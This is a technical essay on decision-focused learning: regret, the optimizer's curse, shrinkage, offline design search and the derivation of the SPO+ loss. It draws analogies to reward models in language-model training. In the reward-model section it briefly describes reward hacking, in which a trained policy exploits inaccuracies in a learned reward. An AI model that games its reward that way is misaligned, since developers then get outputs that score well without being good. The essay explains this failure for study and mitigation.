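# Decision-focused learning and what it implies for reward models

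## The pipeline of prediction, solver and decision

Decision-focused learning is a way of training predictive models whose predictions feed an optimization problem. A delivery company, for example, may predict the travel time on every road in a city and then use those predictions to compute the fastest routes. Developers usually train the predictive model for accuracy, expecting more accurate travel times to give better routes. In decision-focused learning, they train it for the quality of the routes, so the travel times can be inaccurate where the errors don't affect the route. The method draws on machine learning and operations research, which applies mathematical optimization to problems such as routing, inventory and scheduling. It is also relevant to language models, because their developers fit a model of human judgment and then optimize the language model against it.

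The pipeline starts with features, meaning whatever information is available before the decision: the hour, the weather, the current traffic. A predictive model $f$ turns the features $x$ into a vector of predicted costs $\hat c = f(x)$. A solver takes these costs and returns the decision that is cheapest under them. It can choose only from the feasible set $S$, which holds all the permitted decisions, such as every unbroken path from the depot to the customer. What the decision really costs depends on the true cost vector $c$, which nobody knows when the solver runs. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, draws the sequence as a chain:

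$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat c = f(x) \;\longrightarrow\; w^*(\hat c) \;\longrightarrow\; c^\top w^*(\hat c)$$

The vector $w$ represents a decision, $w^*(\hat c)$ is the decision in $S$ that minimizes the predicted cost $\hat c^\top w$, and $c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ is that decision's true cost. Operations researchers call this pipeline "predict, then optimize".

Most work in the field treats the costs as uncertain and the feasible set as known. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) explain in the standard survey, *Decision-Focused Learning*, that this is because an error in a predicted constraint can produce a decision that nobody can carry out. The costs also usually enter the objective linearly, as in the formula above. The best decision then depends only on the average costs given the features, so one predicted number per route or road is enough.

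### Three routes

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between three routes. Today, route A takes 10 minutes, route B takes 12, and route C takes 30. The three routes are the feasible set, their travel times form the true cost vector (10, 12, 30), and the solver returns the route with the lowest predicted time.

The measure of a bad decision is its regret, the true cost of the decision made minus the true cost of the best possible decision:

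$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

In problems that maximize a value, the order of subtraction is reversed. Regret is never negative. The table lists regret alongside squared error for a few possible predictions.

| Predicted minutes for A, B, C | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Regret in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 30 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 10, 12, 60 | 900 | A | 0 |
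| 5, 6, 15 | 286 | A | 0 |
| 11.5, 11, 30 | 3.25 | B | 2 |
| 10, 12, 9 | 441 | C | 20 |

Doubling the predicted time of route C gives the largest squared error in the table but adds no time to the driver's trip. Halving all three predicted times also adds none, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the solver's choice. But an error of a minute and a half on route A and a minute on route B is enough to send the driver the slower way. Errors on route C are harmless only while its predicted time stays above that of route A. If the prediction falls to 9 minutes, the driver loses 20 minutes.

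A perfect prediction always gives zero regret, but the table shows that an imperfect one can too. Regret is a demanding standard because it compares each decision with one made in full knowledge of $c$. Travel times vary from day to day for reasons that the features do not capture, so a model that predicts the average times exactly will still show regret on days when route B is faster.

### Two ways to train the model

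Two-stage training fits the predictor for accuracy and hands its predictions to the solver afterwards. Given $n$ past examples, each a pair of features $x_i$ and true costs $c_i$, it typically minimizes the average squared error:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - c_i \rVert^2$$

The solver plays no part in this calculation. Decision-focused learning puts the regret in place of the squared error:

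$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( c_i^\top w^*(f(x_i)) - c_i^\top w^*(c_i) \right)$$

This is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that it contains the solution of another optimization problem. Scoring a candidate predictor requires solving the routing problem for every example, so training can take a lot of computation. Regret is also hard to minimize directly, because a small change in a predicted time usually leaves the route unchanged and so doesn't indicate how to improve the predictor. Practitioners therefore often minimize a surrogate loss, a function that stands in for regret and is easier to minimize. The best known is the SPO+ loss.

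The choice between the two methods matters only because models make errors, and training determines where those errors fall. It matters most when the model is misspecified, meaning that the class of functions available to it does not contain the true relationship between features and costs. The simplest case is fitting a straight line to a curved trend. Liu illustrates misspecification with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that depends on a single feature. The better route changes when the feature is at about 1. A least-squares line follows the data closely overall but puts the change at 4, which leads to the wrong route for every value in between. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the change in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions.

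A well-specified model has less to gain from training on decisions, because with enough data it approaches the true average costs, which already lead to the best decisions. In the shortest-path experiments in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017), the advantage of training on decisions generally grew as the model became more misspecified.

### Origins and uses

The idea predates the term "decision-focused learning". In the late 1990s, in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, Bengio trained a model on the trading gains and losses that followed from its forecasts, including transaction costs. On noisy financial data, this gave better results than training on forecast error. According to Donti, Amos and Kolter, nearly all the follow-up work stayed within finance. They returned to the general idea in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning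 in Stochastic Optimization* (2017). Their models predict a probability distribution, for instance over tomorrow's electricity demand, and a solver then finds the decision with the lowest expected cost under it. They tested the method on ordering stock, scheduling power generation and trading stored electricity. In the same year, Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed regret, which they called "SPO loss", as a training loss for problems with linear costs. They came from operations research and had vehicle routing, inventory and investment portfolios in mind.

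In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe proposed a framework called decision-focused learning and extended it to combinatorial problems, in which the solver picks from a discrete set of options. The terms task-based, decision-aware and end-to-end learning mean much the same thing. The survey by Mandi and colleagues lists applications from selecting ships for safety inspection to forecasting wind power. It also describes a delivery-routing study that found no advantage over two-stage training and attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

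Two public health programs have used the method at scale. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts demand at each health facility in Sierra Leone and allocates the national stock of medicines to minimize the expected shortage. Its training gives extra weight to facilities that are likely to run short. In the second quarter of 2023, the system served five randomly selected districts out of sixteen. Consumption of the allocated products there was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been under the government's earlier procedure, which was built around an Excel tool. The government then extended the system to the whole country. The new system also pooled data across facilities and used population estimates where records were poor, so the 19% cannot be attributed to decision-focused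 training alone.

A randomized trial in India, reported in *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. The researchers worked with ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening, and health workers can call only a few each week. A model predicts how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, and a solver ranks the women by how much a call would help. The researchers divided 9,000 participants into three equal groups. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks, using a two-stage model to choose whom to call in one group and a decision-focused model of the same form in the other. Compared with the group without calls, two-stage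 training reduced the cumulative drop in listening by 10% and decision-focused training by 31%.

### Reward models and policies

Developers of language models face a related problem, because they want good answers and cannot write down a formula for what makes an answer good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons: a learned function that scores outputs in place of human judgment. They then train the language model, which this literature calls the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality that it is meant to stand for is the ground-truth reward. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, $x$ is now a prompt, $y$ an output, $r_{\text{RM}}$ the reward model and $\pi$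 the policy, and training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) \right] - \lambda \, \text{KL}\left( \pi(\cdot\mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x) \right)$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those used to fit the reward model, where the reward model's scores are most likely to be right, but it also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent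 projects have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model risks reward hacking, in which the policy exploits inaccuracies in the reward.

### Two kinds of exploitation

A solver can exploit errors in the predictions. If the model predicts 9 minutes for route C, which actually takes 30, the solver sends the driver that way because of the error. Training can similarly exploit flaws in the decision loss, the formula that scores a prediction by the decision it leads to. If the loss settles ties in the model's favor, a model that predicts zero minutes for every route gets a perfect score without having learned anything. "Exploit" does not imply intention here, since solvers and training procedures only minimize the numbers they receive, including any errors in them.

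The example with ties comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas, who encountered the problem while defining their loss. When all three predictions are zero, every route is optimal under the prediction, and a lenient loss scores the model as if it had chosen the best one, route A. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead score the model on the worst of the tied routes, which gives the all-zero prediction a regret of 20 minutes rather than 0.

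A developer can detect only one of the two failures by checking the decision loss. When the model predicts 9 minutes for route C, the decision loss that day is 20, so the developer can see that something is wrong. The all-zero model has a loss of 0, which makes it look successful. Two-stage training never minimizes a decision loss, so its only exposure is to the solver exploiting prediction errors. Decision-focused learning can reduce the harm from those errors, but because it minimizes the decision loss, the model can learn to exploit flaws in that loss.

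### What the data record

To compute the regret of any possible prediction on a past day, a developer needs to know the true cost of every route the solver might have chosen, including routes that no driver took. In the standard setting of decision-focused learning, this information is available because each training example contains the full cost vector. For example, road sensors might log travel times across the whole network.

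In practice, the data are sometimes incomplete. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, point out that choosing a route reveals only that route's travel time. Their method fits an auxiliary model to estimate the missing costs and trains partly on those estimates. The health programs' data were also incomplete. In Sierra Leone, the records show who received medicine but omit patients whom a facility turned away. Verma and colleagues had to use data collected under one calling policy to estimate how a new one would have performed.

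Reward models normally have this gap. Razin and colleagues take the ground-truth reward to be unknown and not directly accessible. Developers instead have a set of comparisons, each recording which of two outputs a person preferred. Under the usual statistical model, the probability of preferring one output depends on the difference between the two ground-truth rewards, so the comparisons provide some information about those rewards but not their actual values. The compared outputs also typically come from the initial policy. As training moves the policy toward other outputs, developers need new comparisons to check the reward model on those outputs, which they can collect at a cost.

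## How a solver picks out the errors in its objective

A predictive model can be right on average about every option and still tend to overestimate the value of the one the solver chooses. Suppose a company is choosing among ten projects that are all worth the same amount. Its estimates contain independent random errors, as likely to be too high as too low, and the solver picks the project with the highest estimate. Because the true values are equal, the errors alone determine which project wins. The winner's estimate is too low only if all ten estimates are too low, which happens about one time in a thousand.

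### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when none of the estimates is biased. If the options have equal true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of $0.85s$ with three options, $1.54s$ with 10, $2.51s$ with 100 and $3.24s$ with 1,000.

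The overestimate keeps growing as options are added, but slowly. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study learned models that stand in for laboratory experiments. They prove that the average overestimate of the winner among $N$ candidates is at most $2s\sqrt{\ln N}$ if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They also give cases where it grows at that rate.

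The curse does not depend on the options being equal. Let $v$ stand for true values and $\hat v$ for unbiased estimates, and let $i$ be the option that the solver chooses and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat v_b] \;=\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_i]$$

The first inequality holds because the solver chooses the option with the highest estimate, so $\hat v_i$ is never below $\hat v_b$. The equality holds because the estimate of $b$ is right on average, and the last inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$. On average, the chosen option's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value. In problems that minimize cost, the chosen option tends to cost more than predicted.

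### Disappointment and regret

Smith and Winkler call the gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value "disappointment", which differs from regret. In the example of the ten equal projects, the company expects too much from its choice, but its regret is zero because it could not have chosen better.

Regret appears once the true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. A mistake in the simulation made their disappointment figures too low, and they published a correction in 2007. With a spacing of 1, for example, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The table gives the corrected figures and the average regret that follows from the same distributions.

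| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options' true values move apart, because the choice depends increasingly on those values. When the options are close together, mistakes are common but lose little value. As the options move apart, regret rises at first because each mistake loses more, then falls as mistakes become rare.

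Unequal noise also produces regret. Suppose one project is worth 1 and the company knows this exactly. Every alternative is worth 0, but the company's estimates of them have errors of standard deviation 1. The solver makes the wrong choice 16% of the time with one alternative and 82% of the time with ten, because overestimating any one of them by more than 1 is enough. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favors the options that the company knows least about.

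### Shrinkage

The classical remedy is to pull each estimate toward an average before comparing them, and to pull the noisier ones further. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the Bayesian version that Smith and Winkler recommend, the analyst begins with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, an estimate $\hat v$ with error of standard deviation $s$ implies an expected true value of

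$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat v - \mu)$$

Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Project A is estimated at 8, with an error standard deviation of 1, and project B is estimated at 10, with an error standard deviation of 3. The formula multiplies A's distance from the mean by 4/5, which gives an adjusted estimate of 7.4, and B's by 4/13, which gives 6.5. A therefore ranks above B after the adjustment, although B's raw estimate is higher.

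If the prior and the noise levels are right, choosing the highest adjusted estimate causes no disappointment on average. The adjusted value is the expected true value given the estimates, and the solver's choice depends only on those estimates. But shrinkage reduces regret only when it changes the choice. If all the options share the same prior and noise level, the formula shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the ranking and the regret stay the same.

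The analyst has to know how noisy each estimate is and how much the true values vary. An analyst who overstates the variation in true values will shrink the estimates too little and still be disappointed. A hierarchical model reduces this difficulty by estimating the prior from the whole group of options, but an option unlike anything in the data may have no comparable group. Smith and Winkler's analysis uses this kind of model, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of the approach, tested at Meta, reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.

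### Michaud's charge against portfolio optimizers

Investment managers had encountered this problem well before 2006. In mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, a solver uses estimates of each asset's return and risk, and of how the assets move together, to find the portfolio with the highest estimated return for a given level of risk. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the major problem with this method is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates. The solver puts too much money into assets with overestimated returns or underestimated risks. Michaud wrote that, without constraints, the resulting portfolio can be worse than dividing the money equally among the assets.

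Much of the evidence comes from comparisons with equal division, which uses no estimates. *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007) cites a 1981 simulation by Jobson and Korkie in which equal division did better than unconstrained optimization, and a 2006 study by DeMiguel and colleagues in which none of fourteen optimization models reliably improved on it. Michaud and Michaud also took ten years of returns for 20 large American stocks, generated artificial histories consistent with those data, and ran the optimizer on each. The resulting portfolios varied enormously in estimated risk and return, so even ten years of data left the best portfolio very uncertain.

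The investment researcher Mark Kritzman called this charge hype in 2006. A textbook chapter titled *Error Maximization* lists the supposed hypersensitivity of optimized portfolios among investment fallacies, though it says optimizers do overinvest in assets with overestimated returns. One reason for doubt is that a large change in holdings may do little harm. If two countries' stock markets have almost the same expected return and risk, a tiny error can lead the optimizer to move a large sum from one to the other with little effect on the investor.

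Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's article, tested this using Kritzman's example of eight countries with similar returns. He treated the historical averages as the truth, repeatedly simulated 60 months of returns, and optimized a portfolio on each sample. With the true inputs, the optimizer reached a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 37%. With the simulated data it averaged 30%, while dividing the money equally reached 35%. The optimizer's drop in performance is a form of regret, so the errors did more than move money between equivalent assets. In Kritzman's other example, four assets with very different estimates, optimization did about as well as equal division. Michaud runs a firm that sells a competing optimizer, but the result agrees with the earlier studies.

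### From prediction error to regret

Whether an error does harm depends on how it interacts with the decision, and a short derivation shows exactly how. In the cost notation of the route example, let $\hat w = w^*(\hat c)$ be the decision the solver makes from the predictions and $w^* = w^*(c)$ the best decision under the true costs.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Regret} &= c^\top \hat w - c^\top w^* \\
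&= (c-\hat c)^\top(\hat w - w^*) + \hat c^\top(\hat w - w^*) \\
&\le (c-\hat c)^\top(\hat w - w^*) \\
&\le \lVert c-\hat c\rVert \,\lVert \hat w - w^*\rVert
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of regret. The second adds and subtracts the predicted cost of the difference between the two decisions. The third drops the term $\hat c^\top(\hat w - w^*)$, which is never positive because the solver chose $\hat w$ to minimize predicted cost. The last line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Regret is therefore at most the size of the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions.

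In the route example, with true times of 10, 12 and 30 minutes, the predictions of 11.5, 11 and 30 led to a regret of 2 minutes. The predictions are 1.5 minutes too high for route A and 1 minute too low for route B, so the third line gives 2.5. The prediction error has length 1.80 and the two decisions are 1.41 apart, so the last line gives about 2.55.

When the solver picks a single option from a list, the third line is the difference between the error for the chosen option and the error for the best one. Each contributes at most the largest error on the list, so regret is at most twice that error. *Squeeze All* (2022), a paper on learning by trial which options give the highest reward, derives this version of the bound by the same steps.

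### Which errors are harmless

An error that is the same for every option cancels out in the third line. If the model predicts ten extra minutes for all three routes, the driver still takes route A and regret is zero. The error affects only the predicted arrival time.

The constant has to apply to whole options, not to their parts. Suppose one route has three roads that take 4 minutes each and another has two roads that take 7 minutes each. The true totals are 12 and 14 minutes. Adding 5 minutes to every road changes the totals to 27 and 24, and the solver switches to the slower route because it has fewer roads.

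Small errors are harmless too, unless two options are nearly tied. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) measures the distance from a cost vector to the nearest tie between best decisions, and any error smaller than that distance leaves the decision unchanged. For the true times in the route example, the nearest tie is at 11, 11 and 30 minutes, a distance of 1.41. An error that crosses a tie can cause regret, but only of the order of the error. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows this as a step toward a result about average regret.

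When a solver picks one item from a list, only the order of the predictions matters. Ma and Zhao prove that a model's choices are within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every list if and only if the model never reverses two items whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. This condition allows errors of any size that leave the order intact.

### Why a larger feasible set raises the risk

Adding options to the feasible set gives the solver more errors to select from and can increase the distance between the two decisions in the bound. How much harm this does depends on the new options.

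Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an independent error with the same standard deviation.

| Number of options | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best available value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Searching more options helps here because the winner's true value rises, although disappointment and regret rise too. The gain depends on the new options being measured as well as the old ones. In the earlier example of one project whose value is well known and several whose values are poorly known, increasing the number of alternatives from one to ten lowers the average true value of the choice from 0.84 to 0.18.

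Rare errors also matter when the set of candidates is large. If a model badly overestimates one candidate in a thousand, a random check of a few dozen will probably miss the problem. But if those overestimates are large enough to rank first, a solver that searches 1,000 random candidates will pick one of them about 63% of the time, and one that searches 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time. Ma and Zhao show that a model can have an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) arbitrarily close to 1 and still choose the worst candidate, because a single large error among very many accurate predictions is enough.

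These are constructed cases, so Ma and Zhao also fitted 432 models on three design tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value. In one group of tests, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and regret was as low as 0.33. A check that imitated the search tracked performance better. In each round, they drew a pool of candidates, used the model to choose one, and measured that candidate's true value. After 120 rounds, the check's correlation with search performance was between 0.80 and 0.94. The check requires new measurements, which developers with a fixed dataset cannot make.

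Shrinking the feasible set can help when measurements are not available. Michaud and Michaud cite a 1988 study by Frost and Savarino, who found that limits on holdings made portfolios look worse on the data used to choose them but perform better on new data. The limits exclude some good portfolios, along with many that only look good because of estimation errors.

### Searching against a neural network

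Offline model-based optimization searches a very large feasible set for a new design, such as a DNA sequence or a robot body, that scores well on a property that is expensive to measure. Developers have only a fixed dataset of past designs and their scores. They train a neural network to predict the score, then use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a design in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. The network is the predictive model and gradient ascent is the solver.

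*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes the key difficulty as coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the designs the optimizer will choose. The best designs may lie where data are sparse, and the search can move into regions where the network's predictions are unreliable. Planners that search a learned model of their environment face a similar problem, as do developers who train a language model against a reward model.

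Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, show how badly the search can go. One of their tasks, Ant Morphology, is to choose 60 parameters of a simulated robot's body so that it moves fast. The best of about 25,000 designs in the dataset scores 0.565, on a scale where 1 is the best design in a larger hidden collection. The best of 128 designs proposed by gradient ascent on an ordinary network scored only 0.293. On tasks where the researchers tracked true performance during the search, an ordinary network gave good designs if the search stopped at the right step, but worse ones if it continued.

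Their remedy, conservative objective models or COMs, changes how the network learns. During training, the method takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, which leads to designs that the network may be overestimating. Training then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}\big[\hat f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

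Here $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted score of design $x$ and $y$ is its measured score. The first term rewards accuracy on the data. The second lowers the predictions for designs found by gradient ascent, relative to the predictions for designs in the dataset. The comparison with the dataset matters because lowering every prediction equally would leave the search unchanged. The weight $\alpha$ is adjusted during training to keep the average gap between the two groups' predictions below a set limit. The final search also runs for 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

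Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, and under assumptions about the smoothness of the functions and how the network trains, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true score. This protects against disappointment but doesn't guarantee low regret, because a network can underestimate the score of every new design and still rank the designs badly.

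Across seven tasks, COMs averaged 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best method, which ran gradient ascent on the average of several networks. About half of that lead comes from one task, Hopper Controller, where COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as any earlier method. The averages also count only the best of the 128 proposals. The median proposal from COMs on Ant Morphology scored 0.519, below the best design already in the dataset. Developers who can test only a few proposals may therefore gain much less from COMs than those who can test all 128.

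Later comparisons are less favorable to COMs. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue et al., 2024) compared 22 methods on five tasks. COMs had an average rank of 9.5, not far ahead of plain gradient ascent at 11.6. On Ant Morphology, COMs scored 0.916 and gradient ascent 0.273, but on a superconductor design task, gradient ascent scored 0.510 and COMs 0.460. Conservatism helps where the network's errors mislead the search, but it can reduce performance where the network's predictions for new designs are good enough to follow.

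Tan and colleagues argue that the network should learn the order of designs rather than their exact scores. They compared prediction error on high-scoring designs left out of training with the quality of the designs that the search produced, and found rank correlations from −0.57 to 0.24 across the five tasks. A measure of ranking quality tracked design quality better on every task, but its correlations were still only −0.09 to 0.52. Their method trains on ranking, and its better version had an average rank of 2.2. The ranking loss cannot fully explain this result, because changing only the loss in plain gradient ascent raised the score on Ant Morphology from 0.273 to 0.280, while the full method reached 0.949. The full method also builds its training examples differently and rescales the network's output before the search.

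Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, go further and train mainly on comparisons between the top fifth of the dataset and the rest. Their method had the best average rank of the seven compared, although its score on Ant Morphology, 0.941, was almost the same as the earlier ranking method's. They also derive an upper bound on ranking error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. When they trained on only the worst 60% of designs for a standard two-dimensional function, every method made more ranking errors farther from the data. They conclude that offline optimization has an intrinsic limit. But because the bound is only an upper limit, a large distance removes the guarantee of low error without proving that the search must fail. A network may still extrapolate correctly, but the developer cannot confirm this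 without measuring new designs.

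## Training on decision quality instead of accuracy

Unlike someone searching for new designs, a developer in the standard setting of decision-focused learning can compute the regret of any prediction on the training data. Lowering that regret is harder, because gradient descent relies on calculating how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, then moving the parameters in the direction that lowers it. On a linear problem, a slight change in the parameters almost never changes the regret.

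### Why regret has no useful gradient

Suppose route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 12, and a model predicts 13 for A and 12 for B. The solver picks B, and the regret is 2 minutes. If training lowers the prediction for A to 12.9, or to 12.1, the solver still picks B and the regret is still 2. Once the prediction falls below 12, the solver picks A, and the regret is 0 however much lower the prediction goes.

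The same thing happens in any linear problem. For each decision $w$ in the feasible set $S$, consider all the cost vectors that make $w$ the cheapest choice:

$$C(w) = \{\hat c : \hat c^\top w \le \hat c^\top w' \text{ for every } w' \in S\}$$

This set is a cone, because multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves the cheapest decision unchanged. The cones fill the whole space of cost vectors and meet only where decisions tie. With two routes, the space is a plane, and the line of equal predicted times divides it in half. With three routes, three wedges meet along the line where all three times are equal. A problem with a linear objective and linear constraints always has a best decision at one of the finitely many corners of its feasible set, so a finite number of cones is enough to fill the space.

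Inside a cone the decision is constant, so the regret is constant and its gradient is zero. At the edge between two cones, the regret jumps by the difference in true cost between the two decisions, and it has no gradient at all. The chain rule shows where the signal disappears. For a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{d\,\text{Regret}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\,\text{Regret}}{dw^*}\cdot\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\cdot\frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}$$

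and the middle factor is zero almost everywhere.

Averaging regret over many examples doesn't produce a useful gradient, because a sum of step functions is still flat between its steps. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with 20 observations, two roads and one feature, in which the model is a straight line for each road's cost. Any two lines that cross where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9, and that give the right choice of road on each side, have zero regret on all 20 observations. Minimizing regret without gradients is also hard. One special case is finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes, which can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

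### Deriving the SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced regret with a loss that is never smaller and has a useful slope. Let $z^*(c)$ be the lowest cost achievable under $c$, and let $W^*(\hat c)$ be the set of decisions that tie for cheapest under the prediction. Scoring ties by the worst case, the regret is the largest value of $c^\top w$ in $W^*(\hat c)$, minus $z^*(c)$. Every decision in $W^*(\hat c)$ has the same predicted cost, $z^*(\hat c)$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the predicted cost inside the maximum and adding it back outside therefore changes nothing, whatever the number $\alpha$:

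$$\text{Regret} = \max_{w \in W^*(\hat c)} \left\{ c^\top w - \alpha \hat c^\top w \right\} + \alpha z^*(\hat c) - z^*(c)$$

Three upper bounds lead from here to the SPO+ loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Regret} &\le \min_{\alpha}\Big[\max_{w \in S} \left\{ c^\top w - \alpha \hat c^\top w \right\} + \alpha z^*(\hat c)\Big] - z^*(c) \\
&\le \max_{w \in S} \left\{ c^\top w - 2 \hat c^\top w \right\} + 2 z^*(\hat c) - z^*(c) \\
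&\le \max_{w \in S} \left\{ c^\top w - 2 \hat c^\top w \right\} + 2 \hat c^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c) \;=\; \text{SPO+}
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line takes the maximum over the whole feasible set, which can only raise it. The factor $\alpha$ penalizes decisions with a high predicted cost. When the penalty is large enough, none of these decisions can attain the maximum, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the bound then equals the regret.

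The next line fixes $\alpha$ at 2 for every example. Since $\alpha$ only multiplies the prediction, this sets the scale of the model's predictions. The value 2 is convenient because, under certain conditions on the noise, predicting the average costs then minimizes the loss.

The last line replaces the minimum predicted cost, $z^*(\hat c)$, with $\hat c^\top w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the truly best decision, which is at least as high. This makes the loss convex in the prediction, so a linear model trained on it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

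Rearranging the terms gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{SPO+} = (2\hat c - c)^\top w^*(c) \;-\; \min_{w \in S}\,(2\hat c - c)^\top w$$

The vector $2\hat c - c$ equals $\hat c + (\hat c - c)$, which is the prediction with its error added a second time. The SPO+ loss is the difference in objective value, computed with this vector, between the truly best decision and the decision that minimizes the objective. It is zero only if the truly best decision still minimizes it when the prediction error is doubled.

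The loss has kinks, so training uses a subgradient, which serves as a slope even where the ordinary gradient does not exist:

$$2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right)$$

At each training step, the computer predicts the costs $\hat c$, runs the solver on $2\hat c - c$, where $c$ is the true costs, and passes the difference between the best decision and the solver's decision back to the model. On a road network, this lowers the predicted cost of roads that only the best route uses and raises the predicted cost of roads that only the solver's route uses. The predicted costs of roads that both routes use, or that neither uses, do not change. Any solver will work, because the method needs only the decision it returns. If the model and the constraints are all linear, the training problem becomes a single linear program.

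### The margin

The table shows the two-route example, where the true times are 10 and 12 minutes. The middle columns show the bound's value at each stage of the derivation.

| Predicted minutes for A, B | Squared error | Regret | Best $\alpha$ | $\alpha = 2$ | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 11.5, 12 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 40 | 884 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

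For the prediction (13, 12), doubling the error gives (16, 12). Route A then looks 4 minutes worse than B, so the SPO+ loss is 4. The subgradient is $(2, -2)$, so training lowers the prediction for A and raises the one for B. A step of size 0.5 moves the prediction to (12, 13), where the loss is zero.

With the prediction (11.5, 12), the driver already takes the right route, but the SPO+ loss is 1 because doubling the error gives (13, 12), which would make the solver choose B. The subgradient is still $(2, -2)$, so training continues to push the two predictions apart. At (20, 40), both regret and SPO+ are zero and training stops, although the predictions are far from the true values.

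For these two routes, the loss depends only on the predicted gap $d$, the predicted time of B minus that of A:

$$\text{SPO+} = \max(0,\; 2 - 2d)$$

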